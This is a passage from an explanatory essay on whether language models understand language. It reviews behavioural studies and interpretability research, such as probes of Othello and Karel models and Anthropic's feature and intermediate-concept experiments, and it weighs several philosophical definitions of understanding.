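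Some of the remaining dispute is about definitions. If understanding is defined as an ability, knowledge that a model can't apply on request counts for little. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities may correspond to competence and its answers to performance. If so, a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge. Outside researchers often can't check whether the knowledge is there, because companies can withhold the probabilities. OpenAI removed access to them for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

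### Who kissed whom

*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by asking about people instead of grammar. Its 40 short questions used common verbs, proper names and no negation. One began "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. Each of seven models answered every question three times at any length and three times in one word, giving 240 answers per model. Most of the testing took place in December 2023, with Gemini added in February 2024.

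Unlike the potemkin study, this one included people, 400 English speakers who each answered 20 of the questions three times. They mostly answered correctly and seldom changed their answers, and 51 of them made no mistakes. Taken together, the seven models did no better than guessing. ChatGPT-4 got 83% right, Falcon and Llama 2 each got 66%, and Bard did worse than chance. Models gave the same answer all three times on 66% to 83% of the items, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

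In one of the stranger errors, Gemini was told that "John read to himself, Anthony and Franck" and answered that it was impossible to be sure whether Franck had been read to, partly because what John was reading was unknown. Gemini failed to work out who did what to whom, which is part of even shallow understanding as Casto and colleagues define it.

Other items have less clear answers. After "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", the expected answer to whether Molly was kissed is "no", but this doesn't strictly follow from the text. People answer "no" because they assume that a short text mentions everything that happened, and half of the questions rely on that assumption. It is reasonable to expect listeners to make it, but these questions then test how people use language as much as what sentences mean.

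Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language, and they blamed flaws inherent in language modelling. Their own results give reason to doubt that explanation, because ChatGPT-4 is also a language model and was significantly more accurate than each of the other six models. The average of the seven is therefore weak evidence of what language modelling can achieve. Current models could hardly complete day-long software tasks from written instructions if they regularly confused who did something with whom it was done to. The results are best read as describing the models of early 2024.

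### Languages that nobody speaks

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, reported a test in which the likely wording conflicts with the instructed meaning. They challenged a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" claim, according to which a model's behaviour reduces to fairly superficial regularities, such as which symbols tend to follow which.

The researchers described invented languages in ordinary English and gave no examples of correct output, so the models had nothing to copy. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3, Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning, and Qwen3 without it. Each of the five produced 50 outputs for each of seven prompts.

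One prompt asked for an ordinary English story. A second asked for the same thing but also listed rare letter pairs. A third presented those pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models only repeat what is in the prompt, the second and third should give similar results. The table shows the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list.

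| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | Pairs listed, new language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 0% | 4.2% | 40% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Only the first three rows exclude material such as English commentary around the story. Llama, the only model without training to follow instructions, barely responded. The other models clearly distinguished letters they were supposed to use from letters they had merely seen. But a meaningless string of rare pairs would also score well, so this is evidence that they followed an instruction, not that they wrote in a language.

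**Extra verbs.** Another rule required the models to add an irrelevant verb ending in "-qw" beside every main verb, as in "The baker kneads sings-qw the dough." When a revised prompt stressed that the added verb should be unrelated to the first, all five models produced less closely related pairs but marked fewer verbs correctly. Verbs that occur near each other in English are usually related in meaning, so the models were moving away from the likely wording.

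**Translation.** The hardest tasks had about 15 rules or more. In one, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so copying it changed the meaning. All five models came closer to the answer key than random strings did, but copied fragments of the prompt would probably do so too. The other translation task ruled this out by requiring an answer in numerals and punctuation that the prompt didn't contain. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning scored a median of 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo and Llama 0. Qwen3 with reasoning also produced some exact matches across the translation tasks.

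Those exact matches are the strongest evidence in the study, because a model is very unlikely to get 15 interacting rules right by luck. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 distinctive strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

They claim only an existence proof that models can form abstractions based on meaning, and they explicitly don't claim human-equivalent understanding or reasoning. They also accept that almost anything a model does counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be abstract enough. Someone who uses "stochastic parrot" in that broad sense can accept all of their results.

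The newest of these models came out in spring 2025. Their age hardly matters for the existence claim, since one success by an old model is enough. It matters more for Zimmerman and colleagues' suggestion that predicting text ties models too closely to familiar surface forms. Qwen3 did far better on the numeral task with reasoning on than off, and longer reasoning is one of the main things developers have improved since. It is an open question whether current models still find unfamiliar symbols so hard.

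The study compared outputs with control prompts, answer keys and random strings, but not with people's attempts. Many people would probably fail the numeral task, at least without pencil and paper. A pass is most directly relevant to the use view, which requires a system to learn new kinds of linguistic task with modest training. The story test is also relevant to recovering intent, because both prompts list the same letters and differ only in what the user wants done with them.

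### What inconsistent success shows

Dentella and colleagues take answers that are often wrong and sometimes change as evidence that a model doesn't understand. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree. Its example is planetary motion, which Kepler understood to some extent, Newton better and Gauss better still. But Kepler had part of the truth and could consistently rely on it, which is different from answering the same question correctly two times in three.

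Accuracy and stability together can help distinguish these cases. Falcon got 66% of Dentella and colleagues' questions right and gave three matching answers 83% of the time. Suppose, as a simplification, that it had a fixed answer to some questions and tossed a coin on the rest. Three coin tosses match a quarter of the time, so if q is the share of questions with fixed answers,

q + (1 − q)/4 = 0.83

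and q is about 0.77. Working back from the accuracy, Falcon would have had a fixed right answer to about 55% of the questions and a fixed wrong answer to about 23%, and would have guessed at about as many. A habit of always saying "yes" can't explain this, because half of the right answers were "no". Falcon seems to have had a method that worked on many of these sentences and reliably failed on others. That might be partial understanding or it might be a shortcut, and only new questions aimed at the failures would show which.

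One right answer to a yes-or-no question is almost no evidence of ability, but one exact translation under 15 rules is very hard to explain unless the model represented the rules in some form. A model that produces such a translation but often fails therefore has the ability but uses it unreliably. A user who needs a dependable translator may reasonably not care about the difference.

Under Mancoridis and colleagues' definition, a model has not understood a concept if its interpretation differs from the correct one on even a single text. By that standard, hardly anybody understands "catastrophizing", since the psychologists needed a majority vote to decide which posts showed it. The paper's measurements are more useful than its definition because they show degrees of understanding. A model that misjudges 25% of examples grasps more of a concept than one that misjudges 50%.

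On the intent view, inconsistency may not be paradoxical. A listener can recover the intent behind one sentence and miss it in the next, as people do in a language they partly know. Contradictions are more troubling on the mental-model view, because a system that calls a text a slant rhyme in one conversation and denies it in another doesn't seem to have one stable model of slant rhyme. But the system in that test had no memory of the first conversation, and people might contradict themselves more often if they couldn't remember what they had said.

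Zimmerman and colleagues point out that when a model breaks a rule, its outputs alone can't show whether it never represented the rule or represented it and failed to apply it. Qwen3's results are an example. Switching on its reasoning doesn't change what it learned in training, so even though it fails the numeral task with reasoning off, it has almost certainly learned at least some of what the task requires.

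## Evidence from inside the model

A correct answer can be hard to interpret because a model could have reached it in several ways. Suppose a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have seen that sentence in training, or it may have learned to link Dallas with Austin because people often mention them together. It may also have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Testers can try other cities, but a system with enough shortcuts could pass many such tests, and Block's imaginary machine would pass all of them.

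Some researchers study the calculations that produce a model's answer, a field called mechanistic interpretability. Casto and colleagues used brain scans for a similar purpose. Language models are easier to study than brains because researchers can record every number in a model and change any of them.

### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. For each word or fragment, every layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. To find out whether the activations contain some piece of information, such as whether a text is about a bridge, researchers train a small separate program called a probe:

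1. Choose a layer, and collect some texts that are about bridges and some that aren't.
2. Run the model on each text and record the activations at that layer.
3. Train the probe to predict from the activations alone whether the text was about a bridge.
4. Test the probe on new texts.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which calculates a score

w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe has learned, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If x is (2, −1, 3), w is (0.5, 1, 1) and b is −2.5, the score is 1 − 1 + 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. A positive score means "bridge". A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

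An accurate probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. The noise of a laptop's fan reveals how hard the processor is working, but it plays no part in the calculations. Researchers therefore also use interventions:

1. Run the model and note its answer.
2. Run it again, but partway through, change the activations so that they represent something else, such as a tunnel.
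3. Let the remaining layers finish.
4. Compare the new answer with the one that would be right if the text had been about a tunnel.

Almost any large disturbance will change a model's answer, often to nonsense. If the new answer is correct for the altered situation, that is much better evidence that the model was using the information.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tried both methods on a small language model that they had trained only on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

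The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as E3 and C5. The model never saw a board or the rules, and it was not told that the squares formed a grid. On new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

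They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table shows the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Model before training | Model after training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained model is a control. Its activations still carry some information about the moves, so if the nonlinear probe could easily work out the board by itself, it should have done well on the untrained model too.

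For the intervention, the researchers changed the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, then checked whether the model's top-ranked moves were legal on the altered board. They counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Across 1,000 ordinary positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. Across another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These impossible positions are the best evidence against memorisation, because they could not have come up in the training games. The researchers had to alter several consecutive layers, since later layers tended to restore the original disc from information about earlier moves.

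The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify squares as "black", "white" or "empty". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the same model using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and these probes were almost perfectly accurate. The change makes sense because the model predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features of the board.

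### Whether the probe does the work

The untrained model is an imperfect control because training might give a model a clearer record of the moves without any representation of the board. A powerful probe could then learn to work out the board from that record. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this possibility in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

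Jin and Rinard trained a model on 500,000 short programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Each program followed five examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the text never showed where the robot was in between. Given examples for programs it had not seen, the trained model wrote a program that worked on all five 92.4% of the time. Bender and Koller thought a model could learn meaning from unit tests only if it was equipped to interpret them, but Jin and Rinard had not equipped theirs to interpret the examples.

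As the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard used probes on its activations to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each instruction. They then invented new meanings for the instructions. One version swapped left and right. Another changed the meaning of every instruction, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They trained new probes on the same activations to predict where the robot would be under these meanings. If the activations held only a list of instructions, a probe should have been able to learn the invented meanings as easily as the real ones.

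| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | Every meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63% | 57% | 53% |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 79% | 77% | 67% |
| Nonlinear, two hidden layers | 82% | 81% | 76% |

Accuracy fell for every probe, so the activations seem to contain some information about the real meanings. But the most powerful probe still scored 76% when every meaning had changed, so it may have computed much of the answer itself. The real meanings may also have had an advantage, because the examples show the model where the robot finishes under those meanings, not the invented ones. The study is good evidence that the model represented some of the robot's progress, but it doesn't show how much.

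Jin and Rinard also suggest that the model represented instructions it had not yet written, but the evidence for this is thin. Their best probe predicted the robot's state two instructions ahead with 77.3% accuracy, while assuming that nothing would change gave 75.6%. Probe accuracy rose along with the model's success in the second half of training, but Jin and Rinard didn't alter the model's activations, so they didn't show that the model relied on what the probes found.

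### Intermediate steps in large language models

Othello and Karel have a known state at every step that researchers can check their probes against, but ordinary text does not. Large models also represent far more concepts than they have activations at any layer, so each concept is spread over many activations and each activation helps represent many concepts. Researchers train additional networks to separate these overlapping patterns, which they call features.

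Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a partial copy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million such features. They used the copy to form hypotheses about how the model reached an answer, then tested these by altering the original model. For the question about Dallas, features for the city activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

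In another experiment, researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. They had to make the new features about four to six times as strong as normal, which put the model in a state that ordinary text would not produce.

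Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They show that the model can answer in these ways, but not how often it does.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a broader test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activations that, averaged over a thousand samples of text, made the model more likely to produce that word later. They then looked for these patterns in the middle layers to list the words the model is disposed to say, even if it doesn't say them. When Claude read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed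 the answer from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that need two steps. Exchanging the intermediate concept produced the right answer for the substituted concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This worked only in earlier layers than exchanging the answers did, as expected if the model identifies the animal before it finds the number of legs. That is evidence against the possibility that the pattern for "spider" already contains some of the pattern for "8", in which case there would be no intermediate step.

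### Information that is present but unused

According to Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality*, researchers can distinguish improbable events from impossible ones with 85% accuracy by looking at activity inside larger models. That alone shows only that the information is available. Researchers usually test whether a model uses it by intervening on that activity, and they sometimes find that the model doesn't.

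The Anthropic researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, Claude changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" pattern was equally easy to find in both cases, but swapping it changed only the answer about the author. Claude must have used some representation of the language to write Spanish, so the second result shows only that it wasn't using this one to continue the passage.

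In a further test with 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a fuller representation of each intermediate concept by averaging the activations from many prompts that implied it. They split this representation into a part that matched the word patterns and a remainder. The word patterns accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping them changed the answer to the expected one 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers held the word patterns fixed. A probe could therefore find a concept in a large part of the activations that has little effect on the answer.

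### Three kinds of understanding

Finding a representation inside a model doesn't settle whether the model understands anything. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) try to connect such findings to understanding. They start from the idea, common among philosophers who study knowledge, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what is connected.

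**Conceptual understanding** connects the different ways in which the same thing can appear. The main example is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It was active when the model received a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentioned it in any of several languages. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

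**State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as "Michael Jordan played basketball." Some of these connections are fixed in training, while others have to change as a situation changes. Beckmann and Queloz rely on the Othello studies as evidence for the changing connections, but acknowledge that a board with 64 squares and no hidden information is much simpler than the world.

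**Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule. Their best evidence comes from a small model that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The model quickly memorised the sums in its training data but failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues examined its calculations and found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle. Turning through 55 steps and then 71 on a circle of 113 ends at 13, with no need to subtract. The model combined the angles A and B with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

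cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

On a single circle, 12 and 14 scored nearly as high as 13, so the model did the same calculation on five circles that turned at different speeds. Only the right answer scored highly on all five.

This is persuasive evidence that a model can replace memorised cases with a rule. But the model had only one task, and it learned the rule only when the researchers penalised large weights in training, which pushed it towards simpler solutions. Larger models seem to use rules less cleanly.

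### Many mechanisms at once

Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of the model estimates that the total is near 92. Another part uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

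Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms. A model can store a huge number of them, and nothing in its training restricts it to the best ones, so good methods run in parallel with poor ones. Even the Othello model seemed to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules would do. In tests of logic, researchers found a mechanism that correctly followed the form of an argument, but others that responded to its content could override it. As a result, a model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than an equally valid one about apples being fruits.

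Beckmann and Queloz think that people try to explain as much as possible with as few principles as possible, and can override a shortcut when they notice that it has failed. They conclude that a long run of right answers is a weaker reason to trust a model than to trust a person, because a model may use a sound method in one case and a poor one in the next.

Beckmann and Queloz probably overstate the contrast between people and models. Their evidence about people is mostly about what people aim for when explaining things, particularly in science, while their evidence about models concerns the underlying calculations. Someone adding 36 and 59 mentally may also estimate the total and recall the last digit from memory. The 2026 results also suggest that some of a model's representations serve many purposes. The Anthropic researchers swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the capital,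 the language and the continent, and the same swap produced the correct new answer each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, though, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

### Which definitions the evidence fits

One could object that a program could find the jet stream in the numbers of a climate simulation, but nobody thinks the simulation understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a linear probe can easily read the Othello board, that the model's representation of the board seems to mirror the layout of the squares, and that the model uses it to choose moves. The model's use of the representation is the most important point, but it isn't enough by itself, because altering the simulated jet stream would change the simulated weather too. A better reply draws on Coelho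 Mollo and Millière's condition that a representation must have acquired the function of representing something. Training kept the Othello model's representation of the board because it helped to predict moves, so the representation can be wrong in a way that matters for the task.

Even a representation that meets this condition counts as understanding only on some definitions. The evidence bears most directly on the mental-model view. A model that tracks a game board, or identifies a spider before counting its legs, has at least a simple version of what that view requires. The rich mental models that Casto and colleagues describe, with people, places and motives, are much harder to check for, because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

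If understanding is defined by abilities or competent use, a model's internal workings matter only because they can help predict what it will do next. For example, a model might work out that Dallas is in Texas, then name Austin as the state's capital. It should do better on the same question about an obscure town than a model that has only memorised which cities go together.

The Othello results provide little evidence about whether a model can recover a speaker's intent, since a list of random moves doesn't express one. Levesque would presumably say that the modular addition model can add, like the man with Book B, while Searle would presumably say that it doesn't know what it is adding. The Anthropic researchers take no position on whether the representations they found are related to subjective experience, so someone who holds the experience view can accept that Claude represents a spider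 as a step toward answering "8" and still deny that it understands the question.
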